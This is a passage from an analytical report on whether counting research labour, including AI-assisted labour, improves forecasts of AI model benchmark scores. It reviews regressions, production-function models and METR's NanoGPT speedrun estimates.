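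Some of the advantage comes from the network having more information. For a fairer comparison, Besiroglu and colleagues gave the same inputs to a lasso regression, a linear method that drops weak predictors. The network's squared error was at least 40% lower than the lasso's for every outcome. If the network explained 55% of the variation, for example, the lasso explained at most 25%. The network therefore also gained a lot from its ability to fit nonlinear relationships.

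The measure also works for junior researchers, whose h-index is close to zero whatever their talent. For papers by people with at most two previous publications, h still predicted the outcomes well, while most of the usual measures had little or no predictive power. But the held-out papers were a random sample, so many of their authors probably also wrote papers in the training set, which makes this test easier than one on new authors.

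A measure that predicts citations does not necessarily measure skill at building models. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how closely citations and venue rank reflect scientific merit. Papers are cited for many reasons, including a popular topic or a famous laboratory. An engineer who can keep thousands of chips working through a long training run may have published nothing. Companies also keep many of their best methods secret, so researchers publish less after joining them.

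The measure may also reflect compute. Researchers at rich, highly ranked institutions can usually run larger experiments, which may earn them more citations. If this raises h for their teams, a formula that contains both h and compute could attribute the effect of compute to the researchers.

Another difficulty is that h has no natural unit. An elasticity compares percentage changes, so its value depends on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary. Suppose two teams have scores of 1 and 2, so the second has 100% more human capital than the first. Adding 10 to every score reduces the difference to 9%, but leaves the predictions unchanged because the constant a can adjust.

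### Matching a company's staff to a model

An analyst who has only a company's total labour for each year must decide how much of it to assign to each model, because a benchmark score belongs to a single model. Suppose a company's researchers put in 900 person-years in one year and release one large model, which uses 90% of the training compute, and two small ones, which use 5% each.

| How the analyst assigns labour | Large model | Each small model |
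|---|---|---|
| Full amount to every model | 900 | 900 |
| Equal shares | 300 | 300 |
| In proportion to training compute | 810 | 45 |

Giving every model the full amount makes sense if they all benefit from the same research. A better way to clean data can improve all three models, and using it for one doesn't use it up. Equal shares suit a company with separate teams of similar size. Dividing labour by compute sounds reasonable, since larger projects tend to need more people, but it builds compute into the labour variable:

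log(model's labour) = log(company's labour) + log(model's compute) − log(company's compute)

Labour and compute are already hard to separate, and this rule makes them correlated by construction.

Both papers avoid the problem of dividing labour between models. Besiroglu and colleagues studied models that each came with a paper, so the paper's authors were the team. Whitfill and Wu compared companies in each year instead of models, which left them with only 27 observations.

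The date of the staff count also matters, because researchers do their work before a model's release and often before its final training run. Using the previous year's count would make no difference to the fit if every company grew at the same steady rate, but growth rates differ. According to market-research counts, Google DeepMind had 2.9 times as many staff as Anthropic in September 2025. Based on the growth rates in the same source, it had 5 times as many a year earlier.

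An analyst could instead add up all the work a company has ever done, on the view that old research still helps new models. If a company's staff has always grown by a factor of G each year, the total is:

person-years so far = current headcount / ln(G)

This gives about 20,000 person-years for Google DeepMind and 2,600 for Anthropic, a ratio of 7.6. Research does go out of date, so a compromise is to give less weight to each earlier year:

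labour = staff this year + δ · staff last year + δ² · staff the year before + ...

Here δ is between 0 and 1, where 0 counts only current staff and 1 counts all past work equally. Both δ and the effect of labour would have to be estimated from the data, which is difficult with only a few dozen models.

### AI systems as research labour

A headcount is a good measure of research labour only if each person does about the same amount of work from year to year. That is no longer safe to assume, because AI systems now write code and run experiments. Whitfill and Wu counted no labour from AI before 2025. They consider this very defensible up to 2023 but borderline for 2024, so they repeated their analysis without 2024.

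Their theoretical model includes a way to count AI workers in the future:

labour = people + (algorithmic efficiency × inference compute) / c

The formula applies to an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher. In it, c is the amount of inference compute that one AI worker needs. Inference compute is the compute used to run models instead of training them.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* allows for AI workers of different ability:

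AI labour = inference compute × C^γ

C is the model's capability, calculated as e raised to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The exponent γ sets how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. The paper cites evidence that γ is between about 0.15 and 0.3, so one extra point on the index is worth 16–35% more inference compute. If frontier models kept gaining 14 points a year, their recent pace, the same chips would supply between 8 and 67 times as much AI labour after a year.

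Those numbers are very rough because the values of γ combine results from two older studies with different tasks and models. The formula also requires the amount of inference compute a company uses for research, and the paper found no public data on that. Companies pay for this work through their compute bills, so wage bills don't include it either.

The same paper includes some more direct evidence from surveys and company statements. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The figure in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview was about 4 times. All of these figures are self-reported, and according to the paper their size is hard to interpret, although the upward trend is clear.

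A gain on some tasks also overstates the gain on the whole job. If coding takes half of a researcher's working week and AI makes the researcher four times as fast at it, but the other half takes as long as before, the researcher gets through the whole job only 1.6 times as fast.

The paper also cites Favaro and Clark (2026), who report that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Merged code has passed whatever checks a team applies before adding it to the shared codebase, so this figure is less subjective than a survey. But it measures volume, and AI systems can produce long code that does little to improve a model.

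OpenAI stated in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. It could have gone from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, and these would mean very different things for OpenAI's research. The figure also measures only compute, and a company can use more AI for coding without getting proportionally more research done.

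Adjusting a headcount for AI's effect on productivity can change it a great deal. Anthropic's staff grew 5.6-fold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If AI also made each person 1.4 times as productive over that period, effective labour grew about 8-fold; if it made them 4 times as productive, effective labour grew about 23-fold.

Companies with stronger models can give their researchers better AI help, sometimes from systems they have not yet released. A measure of labour that includes this help therefore depends partly on how good the developer's earlier models were, which those models' scores already show. If every company gained equally from AI, the date term in the forecast would absorb most of the error from leaving that help out.

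## What happened when researchers added labour to compute

Besiroglu and colleagues, who built the measure of human capital from publication records, also came closest to testing Sevilla's idea. They collected the training compute and scores of 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021, and estimated how performance depends on a team's compute and human capital. They wanted to know what share of a research budget should go to compute (their answer was 29–44%), but their published standard errors also allow a rough estimate of how much labour would improve a forecast.

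The study circulated as a preprint in 2022. Thompson and colleagues published a paper on the same subject in *Research Policy* in 2024, according to Research Professional News (2024). Its estimates may differ from the preprint's.

### What the regression measures

The models were tested on two benchmarks. On ImageNet, a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. On MS COCO, it finds and labels the objects in a picture.

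The outcome is each model's improvement over the models that researchers at the time were trying to beat. For each task, Besiroglu and colleagues looked up which older models contemporary papers used for comparison and took the median of their scores as a reference. The improvement is then:

g = logit(score) − logit(reference score)

If the reference score is 75% and the new model scores 80%, g is 0.29. The regression explains the logarithm of this improvement:

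log(g) = year + β · log(compute) + γ · log(human capital) + controls

The year term has a separate value for each year, so the regression compares models with others from about the same time. The controls record whether a model used extra training data and whether it was a new implementation of earlier work. The researchers estimated compute both by counting operations and from the hardware and training time, then averaged the results.

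In the fit that combines the two tasks, the elasticities β and γ are 0.145 and 0.278. Doubling a team's human capital therefore goes with about a 21% larger improvement, which would raise the score in the example from 80% to 81.0%. Doubling its compute goes with about an 11% larger improvement, which would raise the score to 80.5%.

This does not mean that labour matters twice as much as compute, because the human-capital number has no natural unit and nobody can say what doubling it would involve. Compute also varies by four orders of magnitude among the image-classification models, so even a small elasticity can account for large differences in their performance.

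The equation can include only models that beat their reference score, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. This may be one reason the regressions cover only 136 of the 151 models.

### The estimates

The table gives the preprint's main results, with standard errors in brackets. Besiroglu and colleagues fitted each sample twice, the second time adding a steady time trend.

| Sample | Time trend | Elasticity of compute | Elasticity of human capital | Human capital: estimate divided by standard error |
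|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, 96 models | No | 0.111 (0.021) | 0.246 (0.086) | 2.9 |
| Image classification, 96 models | Yes | 0.140 (0.029) | 0.350 (0.085) | 4.1 |
| Object detection, 40 models | No | 0.246 (0.106) | 0.352 (0.165) | 2.1 |
| Object detection, 40 models | Yes | 0.253 (0.090) | 0.319 (0.158) | 2.0 |
| Both tasks, 136 models | No | 0.145 (0.022) | 0.278 (0.088) | 3.2 |
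| Both tasks, 136 models | Yes | 0.176 (0.017) | 0.298 (0.076) | 3.9 |

Human capital is statistically significant in every row except the second one for object detection. The ratio there is 2.02, and with so few models it would have to exceed about 2.05 to be significant at the 5% level.

The researchers also replaced the yearly periods with periods of 6 and 18 months. The estimate for human capital stayed positive in every fit. When they analysed the two tasks separately, it was not statistically significant in 4 of 12 fits, three of them for object detection. The weakest result, for image classification with 18-month periods and a time trend, was 1.5 standard errors from zero.

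I would rely on the standard errors and ignore the significance stars, which are inconsistent. The estimate of 0.246 for image classification has three stars (significant at the 0.1% level) in one table and one star (5%) in another, while its standard error implies a level of about 0.5%. The preprint also lists the same combined fit twice, with a human capital estimate of 0.278 (standard error 0.088) in one place and 0.245 (0.075) in the other. The ratio of estimate to standard error is nearly the same in both, so the discrepancy hardly affects the case for labour.

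Combining the tasks may be a mistake. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a statistical test in favour of it, but the log-likelihoods in their tables (a measure of fit in which higher is better) support fitting the tasks separately. With the time trend included, the two separate fits total −83.0, compared with −95.6 for the combined fit, a gap about twice the usual threshold for significance. Compute's elasticity is roughly twice as high for object detection as for image classification, so the combined figure may average two different relationships.

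### How much labour would improve the prediction

Fitting the equation with and without human capital, then comparing the two versions' errors on held-out models, would measure labour's contribution directly. The preprint includes neither the fit without human capital nor the comparison, even in its appendices. Its only held-out test checks whether the human-capital number predicts citations. The researchers did refit the equation after removing a few models at a time, in up to a million random combinations, and the estimates barely changed, so a handful of unusual models probably did not produce the result. However, the researchers did not try to predict the models they had removed.

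Partial R², the share of the remaining variance that one added variable explains, can be recovered from the published figures:

partial R² = t² / (t² + df)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df is the number of models minus the number of coefficients in the equation, which is about 120 for the combined fit.

| Variable | t | Partial R² | Fall in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
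| Compute | 6.6 | 27% | 14% |
| Human capital | 3.2 | 8% | 4% |

These figures are approximations calculated from the published coefficients, and Besiroglu and colleagues do not report them. The formula is exact only for ordinary standard errors, but the combined fit uses standard errors that allow for uneven scatter. The other combined fits, which use different periods or add a time trend, give labour a partial R² of between about 5% and 12%, which would lower the typical error by 3–6%.

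A 4% reduction is hard to notice in practice. The log-likelihood of the combined fit implies that its predictions of g are typically off by a factor of about 1.70, compared with about 1.74 without human capital. If the formula predicts that a model will score 80%, up from a reference score of 75%, the typical range is 78.0–83.0% with human capital and 78.0–83.2% without it.

The gain on new models would probably be smaller still. A standard correction for the cost of estimating one more coefficient lowers it from 4% to about 3%. The estimate is also imprecise, since moving the labour coefficient up or down by two standard errors gives a reduction in the typical error from less than 1% to about 9%.

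The corrected gain is about 6% in squared error, so labour would only just pass the 5% threshold that Epoch AI used to decide whether a more complicated formula was worthwhile. The data and design features that Liu and colleagues tested on language models lowered the typical error by a median of 14%, but their test differed in too many ways for a close comparison.

### What else the labour estimate may include

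Even this modest gain may not all come from the researchers. A team with a strong publication record often works at a rich institution, which may also have better data and software. The regression's only control for data is a yes-or-no variable for extra training data. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with trade secrets. If strong teams keep useful methods to themselves, the benefit appears in the regression as human capital.

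Uncounted compute is probably a bigger concern. The compute figures cover only the final training run and leave out the trial runs that researchers use to choose settings. If strong teams also run more trials, the estimated effect of human capital will include some of the effect of experiment compute. This makes human capital more useful to a forecaster who has no data on experiment compute, but the estimate will overstate the effect of hiring more researchers.

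Other features of the sample could bias the estimate in either direction. It includes only papers with enough detail to estimate compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues suspect that these come disproportionately from large, well-run projects. That would exaggerate the effect of compute, but the engineering skill in such projects would also raise the estimate for human capital, and they could not tell which bias is larger. Researchers also seldom publish a model that fails to improve on earlier work. Leaving out failures usually makes the estimated effect of an input too small, since a weak team appears in the data only when it does unusually well.

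The standard errors are probably too small because they were calculated as if every model were independent, although some teams published several. If each team had contributed three models with the same human capital, and the residuals of any two of a team's models had a correlation of 0.3, the ratio of the human capital coefficient to its standard error in the combined fit would fall from 3.2 to 2.5. That is still significant, but by a smaller margin.

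A forecaster would face other difficulties using the equation. It predicts an improvement over the reference score, so forecasting the score itself also requires the reference score. It has a separate term for each year, and nobody can estimate next year's term in advance, although the versions with a time trend partly solve this. The human-capital number is calculated from the author list, which usually becomes public at the same time as the score, so an outsider would have to guess who was on the team.

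It is also unclear whether the results apply to today's language models. Besiroglu and colleagues expect them to carry over to other fields because the same architectures work for images, text and code, and performance rises similarly with model size in all three. Those are good reasons to expect compute to have a similar effect across fields, but they provide little evidence about the effect of labour.

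The vision models mostly came from small teams that published their methods, whereas companies now build frontier models with far larger staffs and keep much of the work secret. The human-capital measure would also need changes before it could be applied to frontier models, because it uses the records of at most 20 authors per paper. For a technical report with 200 contributors, it would leave out 180 of them.

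### The missing test on language models

No study appears to have repeated this test on language models' scores using team size, author counts, company staff or a measure of talent. The regression by Mertens and colleagues comes closest, but it identifies developers only by name.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, do include labour in a model of AI progress, but for the whole field and not for individual systems. Their formula is the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard tool in economics:

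Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y measures progress, K is the total computing power installed in the United States, L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts working there, and A is productivity. The researchers set α at 0.2 because about 80% of the value added by American research and development firms goes to their employees. They fitted only the average level of A to the AI data. The formula matches five decades of AI papers and patents fairly well, with R² values of 0.88 and 0.93. For performance on Penn Treebank, an old language-modelling benchmark, the R² is 0.71 on nine yearly observations.

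Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that labour is underappreciated, with an elasticity of 0.8. But that number comes from payroll data and an assumption about how markets work, so the model's good fit is weak evidence for it. If computing power doubles every two years and its elasticity, α, is 0.2, output doubles every ten years even with a constant number of researchers, which is about the rate at which papers and patents grew.

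A formula with compute alone and the same exponent might therefore have done about as well, but the researchers compare their formula only with one in which output doubles every two years along with compute. Their formula also predicts slower growth than they found on machine learning benchmarks, where their combined index of results doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. They suggest that AI's share of all computing has grown, noting that Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

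*Constructing BERT Models* (Cao and Li, 2026) has detailed data on research teams but none on model scores or compute. It examined 4,208 papers about BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and its many descendants. The study used citations to work out which models built on which, and gave each paper a generation number. Later generations had larger and more experienced teams, even after allowing for the year of publication. Labour therefore tends to rise as a line of models matures, which gives forecasters another reason to expect it to correlate with release date.

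Cao and Li also found that the later models received fewer citations, particularly over the long term, and suggest that early models got most of the recognition because they came first. Citations can therefore mislead as a measure of the talent behind a language model, because a strong team that improves on a famous design may look weaker than the team that introduced it.

The main obstacle to a proper test is the lack of staff data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track the number and seniority of their AI researchers by team, excluding staff who build products on top of existing systems. It also suggests tracking how performance varies between researchers, using measures such as the number of code changes each makes, but warns that these measures are hard to standardise across companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also calls for staff figures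 that separate researchers from other employees and record seniority. These figures are intended for models of growth, but they would also allow a test of whether counting labour improves forecasts of benchmark scores.

If labour's partial R² were 8% for language models too, such a test would need about 90 independent models.

### Comparing individual companies

A few companies with unusual combinations of staff and compute, such as DeepSeek, xAI and Meta, might seem to offer a quick way to test whether labour matters. If a small team with little compute matches a much larger rival, or a company's models improve after it hires many well-known researchers, labour might be the reason. Whitfill and Wu have staff and compute figures for DeepSeek, but they did not relate them to its models' scores.

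Such comparisons are sensitive to errors in their inputs. Mertens and colleagues overstated the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, which calls for a 1.0-logit correction. If all of DeepSeek's models needed the same correction, and the slope on compute stayed the same, the company would rise from tenth to third in their ranking. Any explanation of its rank based on its researchers would then have to change too.

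The estimate for xAI is too uncertain to show even that its models do better than those of small developers. The data end before Meta's hiring drive in mid-2025. Once reliable compute figures exist for Meta's later models, a forecaster could check whether they beat the prediction by more than its earlier models did. But a single success would prove little. Performance ordinarily varies between models from the same company with a standard deviation of about 0.5 logits, so roughly one model in six would beat Meta's usual advantage by that much through luck.

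Comparing two companies is harder because other differences between them add to the scatter. Suppose doubling the research staff raises scores by 0.3 logits, and two companies have the same compute but one has twice the staff. With the scatter estimated earlier (standard deviations of 0.50 logits within a company and 0.36 between companies), the company with more researchers would release the worse model about 37% of the time. Detecting the effect reliably would take about 65 such pairs, and far fewer companies than that train frontier models.

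The effect of a larger difference in staff would be easier to detect. If one company in each pair had ten times as many researchers as the other, only about six pairs would be needed under the same assumptions. However, companies that differ this much in staff would rarely have the same compute.

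## How research effort turns into better algorithms

Researchers raise benchmark scores indirectly, by finding better methods that increase algorithmic efficiency and so give a developer more effective compute from the same chips. Economists have studied how research effort affects efficiency, and their results suggest what form a labour term should take and roughly how large its coefficient should be.

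### The research production function

Most of this work uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. Whitfill and Wu apply this version of it to AI companies:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is its rate of increase. K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and the function F combines them into research effort. The constant θ sets how productive that effort is overall.

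The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's results when they work at the same time. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the speed of progress. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. When φ is 1, the same effort always produces the same percentage gain in efficiency. When φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last, for example because researchers found the easy ideas first.

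Labour in this equation determines how fast efficiency is rising, whereas a benchmark score depends on how high efficiency already is. To get from one to the other, an analyst has to add up the effort of all past years. For φ below 1, this gives:

A^(1−φ) = starting value + (1 − φ) · θ · past effort

Past effort is the sum of F^λ over the whole period. Once efficiency has grown many times over, the starting value hardly matters, and taking logarithms gives:

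log(A) ≈ constant + log(past effort) / (1 − φ)

A company that doubled its staff last month has barely increased its cumulative research effort, so its next model should hardly benefit. Cumulative effort is therefore a better basis for a forecast than current headcount.

Economists usually report the ratio r = λ / (1 − φ), the returns to research effort. If effort has long grown at a steady rate, efficiency grows r times as fast. When λ is 1, r is also the elasticity of efficiency with respect to past effort. Since effective compute is training compute multiplied by A, the forecasting formula becomes:

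logit(score) = a + b · log(training compute) + b · r · log(past effort)

With the slope of 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues estimated and an r of 1, doubling either past research effort or training compute would raise a score from 50% to 56%.

The effort term replaces the date term here because the equation attributes every gain in efficiency to research. Like a headcount, the effort term changes the forecast only when effort departs from its trend. For example, if research staff has always tripled each year and r is 1, efficiency has also tripled each year. If hiring then stops, the existing staff keeps adding to the total research effort, and efficiency rises 2.1-fold in the next year and 1.5-fold in the year after.

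After those two years, a forecast from the old trend would be about 0.35 logits too high, predicting 59% for a model that scores 50%. A formula based on current headcount would give too low a forecast, because it would predict no gain in efficiency.

### Returns to effort in other software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated r for five kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production*. For four of them, they measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. For the fifth, the chess program Stockfish, they counted the tests its developers ran each day on a shared testing platform.

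| Software | Returns to effort, r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (logic problems) | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Stockfish | 0.8 | about 0.6–1.1, from its standard error |

The first four estimates each use a single figure for the average pace of progress, such as a doubling of efficiency every nine months in computer vision. With so little data, each result is close to the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of the number of authors. For computer vision, that ratio is 1.45.

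Forecasters have still had to rely on numbers like these. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, takes its returns of 1.25 from the same work. For AI research, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a threefold yearly gain in efficiency and a threefold yearly rise in research inputs, and divides the logarithm of the first by the logarithm of the second to get an r of 1.

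A ratio of this kind is useful only if research effort departs from its past trend and effort was a cause of the earlier progress.

Erdil and colleagues tested this for two of their cases by setting λ to zero, which removes effort from the equation and so corresponds to forecasting without labour. They argue that forecasters should use a measure of effort only if it predicts better than this version, and report that often no measure does.

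Economists have often used the number of American researchers to explain productivity growth in the US economy. When Erdil and colleagues added this number to their model, the fit did not improve significantly (p = 0.13). They had 67 years of data, but the number of researchers and productivity have a correlation of 0.974, so the data contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent years would.

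The result was better for Stockfish, whose number of daily tests rose and fell instead of following a smooth trend. Including this measure of research effort improved the model's fit significantly (p = 0.004). Erdil and colleagues then fitted the model with and without the measure to the first 80% of the data and tried to predict the rest. The version with effort gave the later results about 16 times the probability that the other version did. Over roughly 50 held-out data points, this is an average gain of about 6% in the probability of each, which they describe as a slight advantage.

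In this held-out test, including research effort improved the forecast. But developers run their tests on computers, so the number of tests they run is closer to a measure of experiment compute than of labour. The causation may also run the other way, since developers might run more tests when they have promising ideas. The study does not show that a count of people improves a held-out forecast.

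### A contest with fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, provides more detailed evidence on human effort. Every entry has to reach the same loss on the same machine, with eight Nvidia H100 chips, so contestants can improve only by finding better methods. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 2.

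In July 2026, METR estimated that the 82 records had taken about 1,650 hours of work, less than a year of full-time work for one person. The earlier work was more productive. Up to about January 2025, roughly 330 hours made training about 14 times as fast, or a little over an hour for each 1% gain. The remaining 1,300 hours or so made it another 2.3 times as fast, or about 16 hours for each 1% gain.

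The early gains took little work because contestants mostly copied or adapted techniques that other researchers had already invented. METR estimates that each 1% gain took about 2 hours when contestants used an existing technique, and about eight times as long when they invented one.

A company's own headcount will therefore understate the research behind its models, especially if the company is catching up. An analyst could count the whole field's effort instead, but that total is the same for every model released on a given day. It could replace the date term in the formula but not explain why one developer's model beats another's.

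Since January 2025, each 1% gain has taken about the same amount of research effort, even as training became twice as fast. In the research equation, this means φ is close to 1. Efficiency then grows exponentially with hours worked, so the forecasting formula should use past effort itself rather than its logarithm.

The choice of equation matters for long forecasts. Another 3,300 hours of work by contestants would make training about eight times as fast if each 1% gain in speed still took 16 hours, but only three times as fast if r were 1, because total effort would triple from 1,650 to 4,950 hours. METR doubts that the 16-hour figure would hold over a wider range, and a single doubling of speed is too little evidence to settle the form of the equation.

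### Effort and the size of a single gain

METR interviewed two of the contest's most prolific contributors and asked them about six of their records.

| Record | How the time went | Hours | Gain | Hours for each 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Searching the model for oddities, mostly without success | 25 | 0.7% | 36 |
| 38 | Tuning a method from a paper | 16 | 0.3% | 53 |
| 43 | Tuning a one-line change from a paper | 5 | 1.3% | 4 |
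| 46 | Reading widely about batch sizes, then testing | 40 | 2.0% | 20 |
| 53 | Reworking and tuning an old idea | 28 | 2.4% | 12 |
| 58 | Trying about 30 ideas, one of which worked | 28 | 3.1% | 9 |
| Total | | 142 | 9.8% | 14 |

The hours and gains in the table have a correlation of about 0.5, which is far from statistically significant with six records. For the full set of records, METR had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the hours from the code and the discussion around it. Those estimates explained none of the variation in the size of the gains (R² = 0.00). But among changes of the same origin, such as inventions, those with more estimated hours tended to have slightly larger gains.

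Counting research labour may still improve the forecast even though it predicts individual gains poorly, because a frontier model combines many improvements and luck averages out across them. In the contest, the effort needed for a 1% gain varied 14-fold between the six records but stayed steady over any long run of records.

However, the steadiness may be partly an artefact of the language model's time estimates. These were unrelated to the size of a gain or its place in the sequence, and the average gain also changed little over time, so adding up the estimates will produce a steady number of hours per 1% gain whatever the true hours were. METR points out that the estimates vary a good deal from record to record, with a mean of 13 hours and a spread of 8, but this variation averages out. The interviews offer some independent support for the steadiness, as both contributors felt that finding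 an improvement had not become quicker or slower overall.

The hour counts are rough estimates. For the six records in the table, the language model's estimates totalled 37% less than the contributors' own, with about 7 hours for record 46 instead of 40. To correct for this, METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.62. That range alone would put the total between about 1,100 and 2,700 hours.

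The total also leaves out the time of people who tried but never set a record. METR did not count one of the two contributors' background thinking and discussion, which he estimated at about 500 hours. Part of the eightfold gap between invented and imported changes may come from METR's instructions, which told the language model that inventions take more exploration.

METR also gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, to cover running the model and chips, to beat a training-time record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 cut the training time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, but the contest's maintainer judged only 50–60% of those gains fit to adopt. METR estimates that each 1% cut costs $2,500 when people do the work, so $10,000 would have paid for a cut of about 4%. GPT-5.5 was better value than people only on budgets below about $2,300,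 and Claude Opus 4.8 only below about $3,300.

Between 70% and 90% of the agents' costs went on experiments. The two human contributors each used only $3,000–4,000 worth of computing across all their records, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". That is plausible for a model that trains in two minutes. At a frontier company, where a single experiment can cost far more, extra researchers may achieve little unless they also get more chips.

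### Whether labour can replace experiment compute

How much researchers can achieve without more chips depends on the function F. Whitfill and Wu use a standard form from economics:

F = [γ · K^s + (1 − γ) · L^s]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1) / σ

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either holds back research. The table shows how much research effort would rise if a company hired more people but bought no chips, assuming labour and compute have equal weights and start in equal amounts.

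| Labour multiplied by | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 100 | 35 | 10 | 1 |

For moderate differences between the two inputs, and with natural logarithms, F is approximately:

log(F) ≈ γ · log(K) + (1 − γ) · log(L) + (s/2) · γ · (1 − γ) · [log(K/L)]²

If σ is 1, the last term disappears, and a forecaster could enter labour and experiment compute as two separate terms. If σ is below 1, the last term is negative, so a company with many researchers and few chips, or the reverse, gets less out of its resources than the separate terms imply. The forecaster would then need to add an interaction term between labour and compute.

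Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what AI companies buy. A company that keeps its costs down will use more compute per worker when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and it will do so more strongly if compute can easily replace labour:

log(K/L) = constant + σ · log(wage / price of compute)

They fitted this to their 27 yearly observations of four AI companies from 2014 to 2024, with a separate constant for each company. They estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, a company would use 28% more compute per worker if wages rose 10% relative to compute prices.

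Another version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. It replaces K with the number of such experiments the company could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. This adds the logarithm of training compute to the regression. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is within its margin of error of zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

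The two versions give different results because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute halves but the largest models need five times as much of it, a full-scale experiment costs 2.5 times as much. In the version with raw compute, companies bought much more compute as it became cheaper, so labour and compute look like substitutes. In the version with large experiments, companies spent a growing share of their money on those experiments as they became more expensive, so the two look like complements.

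| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

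Standard errors are in brackets. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but changing how they calculated compute prices moved the raw-compute estimate of σ from above 1 (2.58) to below it (0.89). They also note that if the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute to it should not have changed the estimate of σ, though they consider the data for that version relatively better.

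### The missing data on experiment compute

For both versions, Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute from one press report, which put OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training compute at 1 to 3. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, and they call this the coarsest of their variables. As a result, the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data, although the second version is supposed to measure how companies choose that number.

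The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression. Training compute is one of the predictors, and the outcome, research compute per worker, is now a third of training compute per worker. This helps to explain the high R² of 0.98. The estimate of σ then comes entirely from headcount, so regressing headcount on relative wages and training compute would give the same figure with the opposite sign.

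Later figures for OpenAI imply a ratio of research to training compute of 9 to 1, which is 27 times the ratio that Whitfill and Wu assumed. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Epoch AI based this breakdown on reports of OpenAI's total compute spending and on its own estimates of the released models' training costs.

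A 27-fold error would not matter if it were the same every year, since it would change only the constant. But the ratio can change quickly. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, while its projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the ratio rose over the decade as compute became cheaper, the estimate of 2.58 is too low. The other estimate could be too high or too low.

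*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, and both are among its authors. It proposes that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute their research teams get. As a cheaper alternative, it suggests asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Whitfill and Wu's regressions predict how much compute a company uses per employee, and their data include no measure of performance, such as benchmark scores. A high R² means that the formula describes companies' spending well. Even a precise value of σ would not show that labour improves a forecast, so their estimates do not support adding either a separate labour term or an interaction.

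A forecaster also could not use their figures to separate labour from experiment compute. Experiment compute is always a third of training compute in the data, so the logarithms of the two differ only by a constant, and adding it would give no new information to a baseline that already includes training compute. To include it as a separate variable, a forecaster would need figures that companies do not publish.

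### Gains that come from scale

The research equation attributes gains in efficiency to research, but some of the measured gain may come from growth in compute. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, described earlier, suggest that transformers and a better balance between parameters and data save more compute as models grow.

Extrapolation from the experiments implies that, at 2023 compute levels, transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352 and the better balance reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. The other improvements that the researchers included added a factor of 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360. Transformers and the better balance, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the logarithm of that total. For small training runs, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

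These results differ greatly from those of Ho and colleagues, who had earlier estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold over roughly the same period and credited the transformer with about 20% of it on a logarithmic scale. In their formula, the transformer had the same advantage at every scale, so any advantage that grew with compute would have appeared as general progress over time.

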